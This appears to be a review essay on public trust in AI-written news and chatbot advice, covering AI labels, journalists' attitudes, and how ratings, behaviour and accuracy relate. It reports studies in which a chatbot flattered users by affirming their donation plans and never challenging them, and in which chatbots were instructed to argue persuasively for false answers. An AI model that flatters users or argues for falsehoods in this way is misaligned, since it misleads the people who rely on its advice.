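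The drop in trust occurred only among people with more procedural news knowledge. Those who did poorly on the four questions trusted the organization about equally with and without the label. The drop was largest among people who already trusted the news most, and there was none among people who didn't trust it at all.

In Toff and Simon's study, the most distrustful readers neither penalized nor rewarded the organization for using AI, though the researchers had expected people who distrust journalists to see it as an improvement. So a publisher can't expect that telling readers software wrote the news will win over those who think reporters are biased.

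Readers who distrust all news may also have given the invented organization a low score even without a label, so a label could hardly lower it much further. This might explain the result on prior trust, but it explains the result on knowledge less well, since a person can know little about newsrooms and still trust them.

Researchers also cannot randomly assign procedural knowledge or trust. In the United States, people who know more about journalism tend to trust it more, and people with more knowledge or trust tend to be more educated and liberal, so one of these other traits may explain the difference. Toff and Simon's participants were more educated and liberal than the public, so relatively few had low knowledge or low trust. The researchers acknowledge that they may have lacked the statistical power to describe these groups properly. Some of those readers may well react to a label,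 either positively or negatively.

When the story came with a list of sources linking to the original reports, people who saw the AI label trusted the organization about as much as people who didn't. On its own, the list raised average trust only from 5.6 to 5.8, which was not statistically significant, and made the story seem very slightly more accurate (2.07 compared with 2.01, p < 0.1).

This suggests that the label worried people because they couldn't tell where the information came from. A reader who knows that reporters call people and check documents might suspect that an AI-written story skipped these steps. The links show that someone did report the facts, even if software wrote the text, and they give readers something they can check themselves. By contrast, Prajod and colleagues' detailed disclosure, which lowered trust, mostly described what the AI had done and included an assurance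 that editors had checked it.

The effect of the list is an average over all readers, so it doesn't show that knowledgeable readers in particular found the links reassuring. Toff and Simon could check this in their data, but dividing the sample by knowledge as well as by the two kinds of disclosure would leave small groups. They also suggest testing whether it matters which outlets are listed.

The label might do less harm to an established newspaper than to an invented organization. The name "Intelligent Press" may also have made people think of AI even without the label. Among people who left a comment, 34% of those who saw the label mentioned AI, compared with 19% of those who didn't see it. If some people in the unlabeled group already suspected AI, the experiment would underestimate the label's effect.

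Whether or not they had just seen a label, more than 80% of participants still said that news organizations should tell readers when they use AI. Of those, 78% wanted a note explaining how the organization had used it. Toff and Simon call this a dilemma, because an outlet that discloses its use of AI, as readers ask, may lose some of their trust. Based on the study's evidence, it would lose the trust of the readers who value journalism most.

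### Knowledge of AI

Knowing about AI seems to have a different effect from knowing about journalism. Of Toff and Simon's participants who had heard or read a lot about AI-written news, 16% thought AI did a better job than human journalists, compared with 9% of the others. In 2022 experiments by Jang and colleagues, cited by Toff and Simon, people who knew more about automated journalism preferred it when it had machine-like traits. But enthusiasts are more likely to read about AI, so their interest may explain both their knowledge and their opinions.

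In *The literacy paradox*, Kim and Ryoo (2026) conclude that AI literacy amplifies biases in how people evaluate AI-generated news articles. Knowing more about a technology can have this effect because it gives people more arguments for what they already believe. For example, a reader who dislikes AI news may doubt an article because they know that language models invent quotations, while a reader who likes AI news may trust the same article because they know that the models have become more accurate.

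If literacy strengthens whatever opinion people already have, its average effect could be close to zero even though readers' opinions move further apart. That might be why AI literacy didn't change the label's effect on source credibility in Merle and colleagues' experiment. However, participants rated their own literacy, and those ratings may reflect confidence more than knowledge.

The effect also depends on what people learn about AI. Wang and colleagues found that an AI label was less damaging after a short introduction to generative AI, which mentioned that newsrooms were starting to use it. *Echoes of Doubt* (2025), which tested literacy lessons amid concern about AI-made political disinformation, found that information about generative AI made people less inclined to believe the news. Readers may be reassured to learn that newspapers use AI, but learning how easily it can fake a story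 gives them a reason to doubt any story.

The results of the advice experiments are also mixed. In Experiment 4, people who were more certain that they knew what an algorithm is took less advice overall, from people as well as algorithms (d = 0.29). Their certainty doesn't measure how much they knew, and they may have been more confident in other things too, including their own estimates. In Experiment 1A, people who were better with numbers gave the algorithm more weight.

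### Self-interest, knowledge and confidence

Professional self-interest is the most obvious reason for journalists to dislike automated news. City, University of London's *Robo-journalism's limitations not halting its onward march, report finds* (2017) describes interviews with journalists, editors and executives who had used news-writing software. They thought its stories were one-dimensional and that it could not recognise what was newsworthy. According to the same account, Thomson Reuters alone could use such software to replace "hundreds" of journalists.

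New Statesman (2017) raised the possibility that journalists whose jobs are at risk are biased against stories written by software. It quotes a BBC journalist who said, "I would never, ever, ever have written a story like that," and a CNN writer who called the output "throw away and repetitive." But these journalists knew that software had written the stories, so we can't tell from the interviews whether their criticism was fair or prejudiced. Ordinary readers, who had no jobs at stake, also found template-written news duller than journalists' articles.

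Journalists may also resist automation for reasons other than their salaries. In the interview study *Guardians of the truth*, Kreft, Boguszewicz-Kreft and Fydrych link this resistance to journalists' professional identity, a fundamental part of which is control over creating and distributing news. Even a reporter with a secure job could therefore object to automation.

The Korean experiment is the best evidence against self-interest as a general explanation, because journalists there gave articles higher ratings under a software byline. *Newspaper journalists' attitudes towards robot journalism* (2018) sorted 47 Korean journalists into three types: those who thought journalism was beyond a robot's abilities, those who feared a dismal future, and those who were fairly optimistic despite seeing some threats. An experiment's average ratings could therefore depend on how many of each type took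 part. Journalists may also have reasons to hide their hostility, since marking down a machine's work might make them look insecure.

Self-interest can't explain Toff and Simon's results, because most of their participants had no career in journalism to protect. Better knowledge of what reporting involves is a more convincing explanation, particularly because a list of sources removed most of the penalty. It would also explain why Dutch journalists found a computer less trustworthy as a writer but no less expert, since they know that a fluent match report can give the wrong score.

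Still, knowledgeable readers didn't rate the story as less accurate, as they should have if they had noticed errors or omissions in the text. Their knowledge seems to have affected what they inferred from the label, not how well they read the article. Dolan reports that in the byline experiment with the aspartame story, readers with more media literacy also tended to assume that AI had done most of the writing. Knowing how newsrooms work may therefore lead people to infer more from a label about how the outlet made the story, whether or not they are right.

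Confidence in their own judgment is the explanation that best fits the national security professionals. They discounted advice from people as well as from algorithms, and a survey about Tesla's sales didn't threaten their jobs. Their confidence doesn't seem to have come from being more accurate, since they forecast no better than lay people when both groups had human advice. Admissions officers may have had better reason to be confident, because they had read each applicant's whole file.

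Confidence is harder to use as an explanation for how people judge news, because readers don't usually have their own version of the story to defend. Journalists are an exception, since someone who has written hundreds of match reports can easily imagine how they would have written the one they are reading, and may compare the two.

An experiment could separate these explanations by showing journalists the same article credited to AI, an unnamed reporter or a reporter at a rival paper. Researchers would tell a random half of the journalists that their own newsroom planned to automate such stories. If self-interest matters, hearing this should lower ratings most when the article is credited to AI. If journalists think they could write a better article, they should rate it lower regardless of who is credited.

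## Whether people act on the source they rate more highly

Nobody checked whether the journalists in these experiments would have published the articles they rated. Most studies of AI-written news measure only ratings, while advice experiments that use weight on advice (WOA) often don't collect ratings. Researchers could use either measure alone if people reliably followed the source they rated more highly.

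*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else, from reliance, which is acting on their advice. It cites earlier research in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system that gave it.

Meta-analyses also suggest that results depend on what is measured. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation of AI in studies of attitudes than in studies of behavior. Huang and Wang (2023), in *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, pooled 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. They found that AI was about as good as humans at changing perceptions, attitudes and behavior, but worse at changing what people said they intended to do. So stated intentions can be a poor guide to behavior, although these outcomes came from different studies. A better test would measure ratings and behavior in the same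 people.

### Dividing a lottery prize

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with 572 participants. About 150 of them acted as advisers. The rest had a live text chat with either ChatGPT-5.5 or one of the advisers, or received no advice, and then decided how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision, and truthfully told people whether they would be chatting with a person or an AI.

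People thought much more highly of the chatbot, but donated about the same amount:

| Measure | Advised by chatbot | Advised by person | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| How trustworthy the adviser was | 5.64 | 4.35 | 0.92 |
| How convincing the advice was | 5.01 | 3.45 | 0.91 |
| How much the advice changed their mind | 2.92 | 2.43 | 0.27 |
| Average donation | £25.8 | £28.3 | about −0.1 |

People who received no advice donated £30.4 on average. None of the differences in donations was statistically significant. The d for donations was estimated from the paper's confidence intervals.

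The chatbot's large lead in trust didn't produce a similarly large difference in donations. But the experiment doesn't show that the chatbot had no effect. Judging by the test statistics, its advice could have lowered the average donation by as much as £10 compared with no advice, or raised it by about £1. The paper's full title, which says that neither kind of advice changes behavior, is therefore too strong.

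Average donations also don't measure whether people followed the advice. Suppose a woman plans to give £30, the chatbot tells her that £30 is a generous choice, and she gives £30. She has followed the advice without changing her donation. To find out whether people followed the chatbot more than the person, a study would need to compare each final donation with the adviser's recommendation.

### Why the higher ratings made so little difference

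When they named a sum, the chatbot and the human advisers suggested almost the same amount, £36.7 and £35.9 on average, so someone who trusted one more than the other had little reason to donate a different amount. However, the chatbot named a sum in 64% of its conversations and the human advisers in 33%, so many people received no figure to follow.

The chatbot's suggestions seem to have depended heavily on the user. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly to make the donation decision, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation it recommended giving far less, apparently because it adapted to what people already wanted to do.

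The chatbot also affirmed users' plans more often than human advisers did, in 87% of conversations compared with 47%, and it never challenged a plan outright. Endorsing a plan gives the user no reason to change it, and people's initial preferences accounted for roughly two-thirds of the variation in their final donations.

Agreement explains the chatbot's high ratings less well than perceived rationality does. Among people advised by the chatbot, those who felt it had agreed with them trusted it only slightly more (r = 0.22) and didn't find it significantly more convincing. Trust was much more closely related to how rational people thought the chatbot was (r = 0.80).

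Participants may have thought the chatbot rational because it wrote more, with 525 words per conversation compared with 65 for the human advisers, and more often gave facts about the charity and reasons for its recommendations. The ratings therefore don't show that people would prefer the chatbot if both had given the same advice.

Giving reasons may improve an adviser's ratings without making people more likely to follow the advice. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* found that people followed moral advice as readily without an argument as with one, whether the researchers attributed it to a chatbot or to a moral adviser. The researchers suggest that people use advice as an easy way out of a dilemma. If so, a recommendation without reasons may be enough.

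Only 64% of those advised by a person believed it was a person, whereas everyone advised by the chatbot recognized it as an AI. Maier and colleagues repeated their main analyses with only the people who believed they had a human adviser. The results for donations and most ratings were the same, but the difference in how much people said the advice had changed their minds was no longer significant. The repeated analyses are reassuring but not conclusive, because people who believed their adviser was human may have had better conversations than those who doubted it.

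### When ratings and behavior agree

If similar recommendations explain the result, people should behave differently when their advisers recommend different things or argue with different force. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a fundraising experiment in which either an AI or a professional canvasser tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. People who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than those who had a neutral chat, and people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than those who had a neutral chat.

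People also rated the AI higher than the canvassers, for example on the strength of its arguments. So the better-rated source had a larger effect on real donations, probably because the AI was used to raise money rather than to help people decide. When the researchers gave people a new donation decision about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect of either the AI or the canvassers.

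People's ratings and behavior can also both favor human advice. Babin and Chauhan (2026), in *Chatbot or Humanaut?*, studied advice in three economic games in which people could cooperate or share money. Players preferred human advice to AI advice, were willing to pay more for it, and behaved more generously and cooperatively after receiving it. But the humans appealed more to social norms and the AI talked more about risk and strategy, so the players may have responded to what the advice said rather than who gave it.

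In other experiments, the source of the advice made little difference to how people behaved. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, found that advice promoting dishonesty made people more dishonest whether an AI or a human had written it. In a later experiment cited by Maier and colleagues, *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), the source of the advice affected how responsible people seemed for a selfish choice, but not how much others would pay to punish them.

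### Policy messages with different labels

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) changed only the label on a message, whereas the donation experiment changed both the adviser and the advice. They asked 1,601 Americans how far they agreed with a position on a policy, such as paying college athletes, on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants then read a short message in favor of that position and answered again. GPT-4o wrote every message, but some participants read that it came from "an expert AI model," others read that it came from a human policy expert, and the rest read nothing about the author.

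In Gallegos and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the messages raised support by 9.74 points on average: 9.4 points when labeled as from AI, 10.7 when labeled as from a human expert, and 9.4 with no label. The differences were not statistically significant, although nearly everyone in the AI group believed the label.

The margin of error is wide enough that the AI label could have modestly reduced the message's effect, by up to 1.7 points (a little under a fifth) compared with no label and up to 2.9 points (about a quarter) compared with the human expert label. Older participants did respond significantly less to the AI label than to the human one.

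The AI label didn't significantly lower ratings in this experiment either, so the result doesn't show that people rate AI's work lower but are persuaded by it anyway. Participants rated the message's accuracy at 63.5 out of 100 with the label and 63.9 without it. In the British experiment on universal basic income, an AI label lowered perceived accuracy by about 4% of the scale, and this experiment would probably have detected a drop that large.

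The word "expert" may explain the difference, since British readers who saw "generated by ChatGPT" were given no assurance of expertise. Gallegos and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of AI and claimed expertise, and that a more skeptical label might do more harm.

Other experiments have found that the source affects persuasion. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes one in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. The conversation weakened their belief in the theories, especially when they thought they were talking to a human.

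Labels may also matter more for pictures than for arguments, because a reader can judge an argument without knowing who wrote it, while an invented photograph is no evidence that something happened. In two experiments reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, warning labels on AI-made images reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. The labels had a smaller effect on people's stated willingness to share the images (0.15 and 0.11), so here too they changed ratings more than intentions.

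### From opinions to petitions

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models try to persuade 14,779 British adults to support real petitions and sign them. Signing took more effort than expressing support in a survey, because people had to go to another website and enter a name and email address. In the larger of their two experiments, a conversation with the AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign.

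When the AI focused on facts about the issue, it was among the most effective at increasing support for the petition, but it had the smallest effect on signing (16.2 points). A strategy that combined several techniques had the largest effect on signing (23.7 points). The researchers suggest that facts persuade people who are unconvinced, but that getting existing supporters to act takes something other than facts.

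In one experiment, the correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05 across 15 versions of the conversation. In the other, it was 0.18 across eight strategies. With so few versions and strategies to compare, the true correlation could still be moderate. But finding that one message is more convincing than another doesn't show that it will also get more people to act.

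### Choosing what to read

For a newspaper, the most important behavior is reading. In the Swiss experiment, *Willingness to Read AI-Generated News Is Not Driven by Their Perceived Quality*, 599 people rated excerpts from political news articles before learning who had written them. Journalists at the public broadcaster SRF wrote the originals. ChatGPT rewrote some of these and produced others from only the headline and opening lines. Participants were then told how the articles had been made and said how willing they were to continue reading and to read AI-generated news in future.

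| Average rating (1–5) | Journalist | Rewritten by AI | Generated by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility, before disclosure | 3.39 | 3.37 | 3.38 |
| Willingness to continue reading | 2.48 | 3.08 | 3.18 |
| Willingness to read AI news in future | 2.37 | 2.34 | 2.46 |

People found the articles equally credible, but were more willing to continue reading when they had just learned that AI was involved. The difference was over half a standard deviation for the fully generated articles. The researchers suggest curiosity as a reason. Learning that a machine had written an article might have made people want another look at it, which would fit the fact that they were no more willing to read AI news in future.

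This is weak evidence about what people actually read, because participants only said what they would do. They also didn't rate credibility again after the disclosure, so they may have become more curious about the articles while trusting them less.

*Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?* (Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues, 2025) instead had people choose between headlines before reading anything. The researchers showed 2,011 American supporters of the two main parties five pairs of invented Facebook posts. The posts were attributed to Fox News, MSNBC, CBS News or a fictitious outlet called "AI News," which supposedly published stories without human involvement. Half of the participants picked the more trustworthy post in each pair, and the other half picked the one they would rather read.

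If people had no preference, they would pick each type of outlet 50% of the time. The actual figures were:

| Outlet | Picked as more trustworthy | Picked to read |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan outlet on the participant's side | 64% | 58% |
| "AI News" | 41% | 45% |
| Partisan outlet on the other side | 40% | 42% |

People therefore treated AI much like the other party's news channel rather than as a neutral alternative to it, even if they trusted AI in general.

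Some of the friendly outlet's lead came from the headlines and bylines shown with it. For example, "AI News" never had a human byline. After adjusting for such differences, the friendly outlet led "AI News" by 15 percentage points on trust but only 8 on reading. The lead may be smaller on reading because people can find a headline interesting even if they doubt its source.

The byline had a more consistent effect. People were 11 points more likely to pick a post as trustworthy, and 10 points more likely to pick it to read, when it had a human byline rather than an AI one. In one exploratory result, however, people still trusted outlets on their own side more when a story carried an AI byline, but no longer preferred to read them.

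Zoizner and colleagues describe choosing which post to read as behavior, but no participant opened an article. Different people answered the questions about trust and reading choice. This stopped participants from making their two answers consistent, but it also means the results don't show whether the same person would trust one post and read another.

The Swiss and American results may differ because of when people learned about the AI. The Swiss participants had already read part of the article and had no alternative, whereas the Americans had seen only a headline and could pick something else.

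Four experiments on advice with 3,308 Americans, reported in *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice* (Böhm, Jörling and colleagues, 2023), support this explanation. People thought an author was less competent when they knew it was an AI, but they rated its advice just as highly and were about as willing to share it. In the final experiment, people read two pieces of advice without knowing who had written them and rated the AI's higher than the human expert's. But when they then chose who should advise them on another topic, only 23% chose the AI, or 32% if they had first learned which advice was the AI's.

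An AI's reputation may therefore matter more when people are choosing whom to ask or what to read than when they already have the advice or article. If so, an experiment in which everyone gets the same text will miss much of the negative effect of an AI label, because participants can't choose to read something else.

### Measuring both in one experiment

People's ratings do sometimes match their behavior. In *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026), people's stated trust in an AI aid was broadly consistent with how often they followed its advice. To find out when this holds, an experiment would need to measure ratings and behavior in the same people, with real consequences.

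*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) combined survey questions about trust with a game played for money. Participants could send up to 100 points to an AI, which received triple that amount and decided how much to return. The game measures whether people expect an AI with its own interests to treat them fairly, so someone might refuse to send it any points and still take its advice on a charity.

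A better design would adapt the lottery experiment. Participants would first say how much they planned to donate, then read identical advice credited to either a chatbot or a human expert. The advice would recommend £15 more than the plan for some people and £15 less for others. Researchers could then calculate WOA and distinguish people who followed the advice from people who felt generous. Half the participants would rate the adviser before making their final decision and half afterwards, to show whether giving a rating changes that decision.

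The experiment would also need to be larger. With about 145 people in each advice group, Maier and colleagues could reliably detect a difference in donations only if it was about £8 or more. Many labeling effects on ratings are about 0.2 standard deviations, and detecting a difference of that size would take roughly 400 people per group.

For news, researchers could build a working news page and record which stories people open and how long they read. Some readers would see the AI label beside the headline and others only after opening the story, and all would rate the credibility of what they read. If the label mainly discourages people from choosing a story, it should reduce clicks when it appears beside the headline but have little effect on reading time when it appears inside the story.

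## Whether trust follows accuracy

When people follow an adviser they trust, their results depend on how good the advice is. To tell whether people give an algorithm's advice too much or too little weight, researchers have to know how accurate the advice is and work out how much weight it deserves.

### Too little weight on good advice

In an experiment by Logg and colleagues, 671 people did a visual estimation task and received advice. Some read that the advice came from one person chosen at random from 314 earlier participants, while others read that it came from an algorithm based on the estimates of all 314.

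A randomly chosen person is on average about as good at the task as the participant, so that person's advice should get a weight (WOA) of 0.5. The algorithm averaged 314 people's estimates. If those people were as good as the participant and made independent errors, Bednarik and Schultze's formula gives their average a weight of 314/315, which Logg and colleagues round to 1.

| Adviser | Average WOA | Weight deserved | Shortfall |
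|---|---|---|---|
| One random person | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.26 |
| Algorithm averaging 314 people | 0.34 | 1.0 | 0.66 |

Participants gave the algorithm's advice more weight than the person's (d = 0.33), but they also underused it by more, meaning that the weight they gave it fell further short of what it deserved (d = 1.30). The algorithm's advice deserved 0.5 more weight than the person's, and participants gave it only 0.1 more.

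Suppose a woman's first guess of a man's weight is 20 pounds too low and the algorithm's estimate is exactly right. If she moves 34% of the way toward the algorithm's estimate, her final guess will still be about 13 pounds too low.

Participants may not have realized how good the algorithm's advice was. They read that it was "based on" 314 people's estimates, but not that it averaged them, and Larrick and Soll found that many people don't appreciate how much averaging improves accuracy. A few participants may also have been unusually good at the task and right to rely less on the advice. But most people can't be much better than the average participant, so skill is unlikely to explain a shortfall of 0.66.

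The experiment couldn't reveal the opposite mistake. Since the algorithm deserved nearly all the weight, hardly anyone could give it too much.

### Two kinds of mistake

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines overreliance as accepting incorrect advice from an AI, and underreliance as rejecting correct advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) identifies both by comparing people's first answers with the advice and with what they do next:

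| First answer | AI's advice | Keeps first answer | Changes answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Underreliance | Correct reliance on AI |

WOA alone can't distinguish these outcomes. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that WOA describes how far people rely on advice, and that whether they should is harder to measure. A WOA of 0.8 would be a little low if the advice were the average of 314 guesses, and much too high if it were a guess by someone who hadn't seen the photograph.

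The same people can trust AI too little and too much. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from two AIs. They missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help, while the AIs misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer. These percentages have different bases, so they are only roughly comparable. Agreement between two AIs is a sensible sign of accuracy, but when both agreed on a wrong answer, they misled the teams more than 10% of the time.

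### Chatbots that are always wrong

To see how people respond to bad advice, Jones, Wong and colleagues controlled a chatbot's accuracy in the four experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. In the main version of the procedure, they then discussed five of the questions with the chatbot, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

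On the first four of these questions, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

In Experiment 1 (123 people) and Experiment 2 (128), the fifth question was one the participant had been very unsure about, and the chatbot was right about half the time. In Experiment 3 (420), it was the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the chatbot was always wrong. About half the people in Experiment 3 saw a one-line hint from an AI instead of having a conversation. The Experiment 3 figures below are for the 203 who had a conversation.

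| Share who switched to the chatbot's answer on the fifth question | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: unsure, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: unsure, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: confident, with feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| Experiment 3: confident, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |

When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they relied more on chatbots with better records. Without this feedback, the chatbot's record made no significant difference. The gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35), so it isn't good evidence that people preferred the chatbot that had always been wrong. They apparently couldn't tell the two chatbots apart well enough to treat them differently.

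The 67% in Experiment 3 is the share of these participants who gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of and followed the chatbot's wrong one on the fifth question. Following the chatbot was sensible, because it had been right on all four earlier questions. The researchers had picked those questions so that each participant had been confident on all four but wrong on two, and feedback had revealed this.

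Even after feedback, some people also trusted the worst chatbot too much. In Experiment 1, 61% adopted its answer after seeing it get four questions wrong in a row, although they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. They had been so unsure of their first answers that about 40% might have switched just by guessing, but guessing doesn't explain the other 20 points or so. With only two possible answers, people can get every question right by picking the opposite of what an always-wrong chatbot recommends.

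People were better at resisting false arguments when they were already confident. Pooling their experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that chatbots were about 17 percentage points more persuasive when arguing for the truth than against it if participants started out 90% confident. The difference was only about 1 point if they started out 50% confident. People mostly ask chatbots about things they are unsure of, which is when they are least able to resist false arguments. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. Participants were wrong on 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence.

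Without feedback, participants who doubted a chatbot's claims did not come to doubt the chatbot itself. In Experiment 3, when the chatbot disagreed with them on the first four questions, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. Many therefore resisted its false arguments, but on the fifth question they were no warier of a chatbot that had made four false arguments. Jones and colleagues suggest that these people felt sure enough to keep their own answers, but not sure enough to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable.

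The results are a poor estimate of how often people accept a chatbot's ordinary mistakes. The researchers told the chatbots to argue for assigned answers as persuasively as possible and let them make false claims. A chatbot that makes an honest mistake might back down when a user objects, but these rarely did. The arguments seem to have mattered a lot, since only 16% to 19% of people followed the one-line hints in Experiment 3 when they got no feedback. Participants in the first three experiments were also psychology students at one university, and nobody earned money for being accurate.

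### Chatbots compared with human advisers

In Experiment 4, 263 participants received advice and another 123 gave it. The human advisers, like the chatbots, had to argue for assigned answers. Everyone who received advice also got feedback. Across all five conversations, they ended up agreeing with chatbots 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time.

The researchers assigned answers to both kinds of adviser in the same way, so greater accuracy doesn't explain the chatbots' lead. Unlike the 2019 experiments on algorithm appreciation, this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of believing that an adviser is an AI. The instructions mentioned only "an advisor," though 94% of people with a chatbot recognized it as an AI. The chatbots also wrote messages about four times as long as the humans' and, when defending a right answer, made false statements in about 5% of conversations,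 compared with 35% for the humans.

Participants were more likely to follow a chatbot with a better record, but a human adviser's record had no significant effect. On the fifth question, 90% of participants switched to the answer of a chatbot that had always been right, compared with 55% for one that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. People may think that past performance is a better guide to future performance for machines than for people. Or the human advisers may have explained their right answers so badly that participants gave them little credit for being right.

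Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in chatbots starts high and that people lose it when they see mistakes, much as forecasters lost confidence in a statistical model after seeing it err. In the first conversation, before either kind of adviser had a record, participants changed their minds 83% of the time when a chatbot disagreed with them and 50% of the time when a human did. But trust can also rise. In one exploratory comparison, a good record increased how often chatbots changed participants' minds from 74% to 90%.

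### Judging one answer at a time

An adviser's record is less useful when the adviser is right about some questions and wrong about others, because people have to judge each answer separately. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested this with reasoning puzzles whose intuitive answer is wrong. Participants could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly.

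In the third experiment, with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned straight away whether they were right. Among those who opened the chat, this group rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without payment or feedback. They also followed its accurate answers slightly more often (92% versus 88%). They were therefore better at telling good advice from bad, but they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

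The experiment can't separate the effect of feedback from that of money, but there is some evidence about money alone. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people across five experiments about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong, and participants could always answer "I don't know."

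In the second study (812 people), participants without AI said they didn't know 17% of the time, compared with 1% of the time for those who could consult it. Access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9.

When participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, those with AI asked for its advice slightly less often, and their accuracy rose to 17%. But they still said "I don't know" only 2% of the time. An answer with a 17% chance of being right loses 6.6 cents on average, while saying "I don't know" cost nothing. In two later studies, payment made people with AI somewhat more willing to say they didn't know, but still far less willing than people without it.

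These participants may have been reasonable to trust the AI, since more advanced models often answered most of the questions correctly. Someone whose chatbot is usually right about films has no obvious way to tell that its answer about a uniform is wrong. The chatbot's tone may make such errors even harder to spot. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgment followed the confidence an AI expressed, even after they had stopped using it. Feedback reduced this effect but did not remove it.

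Accepting a chatbot's false answers and underusing an algorithm's good estimate could both result from adjusting too little to the quality of advice. In the benchmark experiment, participants gave only slightly more weight to advice that was far better. In the chatbot experiments, participants without feedback relied on a consistently wrong adviser about as much as on one that had always been right. If people do adjust too little, whether they trust an algorithm too much or too little depends largely on how good it is.

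### AI labels on true and false posts

Readers of news and science have a similar problem, because they can learn from an AI label who wrote a text but not whether it is true. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, showed 433 people in China eight short posts about food safety and disease prevention, all written by ChatGPT in the style of the social media platform Weibo. Four were accurate, and four repeated rumors that an official Chinese website had debunked. Some posts, chosen at random, carried a red warning that the content "was detected as being generated by AI."

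Lin and Zhang expected the label to make people read more carefully, and so find false posts less credible and true ones more credible. Instead, the label lowered the credibility of true posts by 0.21 points on a five-point scale. It raised the credibility of false posts, and the regression coefficients seem to imply an increase of about 0.7 points. Since the labels were random, they carried no information about which posts were true, and ideally readers would have ignored them.

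The proposed explanation is that the AI label may trigger the machine heuristic, so readers assume a factual-sounding falsehood is objective and examine it less closely. On a true post, the label may make readers think less of the post's explanation because it seems to lack a human expert's knowledge and accountability, and because the label reminds them of the stereotype that AI is competent but cold.

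The researchers offered this explanation after seeing the results, and they measured neither process. It's also unclear why the machine heuristic would help false posts more than true ones, which sound at least as factual. A simpler possibility is that the label made readers less sure of their own judgment, which pulled their ratings toward the middle of the scale. The researchers had kept only true posts that scored above 3.5 in a pretest and false ones that scored between 1.5 and 2.5, so ratings that moved toward the middle would fall for true posts and rise for false ones.

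Disliking AI did little to protect people from false posts. People with more negative attitudes toward AI marked down labeled true posts more heavily on both topics, but their attitudes reduced the label's boost to false posts only on food safety.

The design also limits how far the result applies. The study used only two true and two false posts on each topic and measured credibility with one question. Participants knew that some posts were incorrect and saw posts with and without labels, so they may have treated the label as a clue to accuracy. The researchers also removed usernames, likes and comments, which people on social media might use to judge a post. They suggest that Chinese readers' relatively favorable views of AI may explain why the result differs from Western ones.

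The lower ratings for true posts fit other research, such as the British experiment by Wang and colleagues. In two experiments with 11,044 people, *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found that labeling AI-made images lowered belief in the political news posts that contained them. The increase for false posts is much more surprising. At 0.7 points, it would be over four times the British penalty of 0.16. If other researchers reproduce it, platforms that label AI posts to fight misinformation may be making false posts more believable. For now, there is better evidence that labels reduce belief in true information than that they increase belief in false information.

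### When nobody finds out who was right

Feedback seems to help people match their trust to an adviser's accuracy, but they often don't get any. People can check a forecast of tomorrow's weather within a day, but may wait years to check a long-range forecast. Even when they know the outcome, it may have several causes. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice about a job application and is turned down can't tell whether the advice was bad or another candidate was better.

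News readers probably get even less feedback. A fan who watched a match will notice if an automated report has the wrong score. But someone who reads an AI-written story about a factory closing in another country may never learn that it was false. Even if the outlet corrects it or another source contradicts it, the reader would have to see the correction and remember where they read the story.

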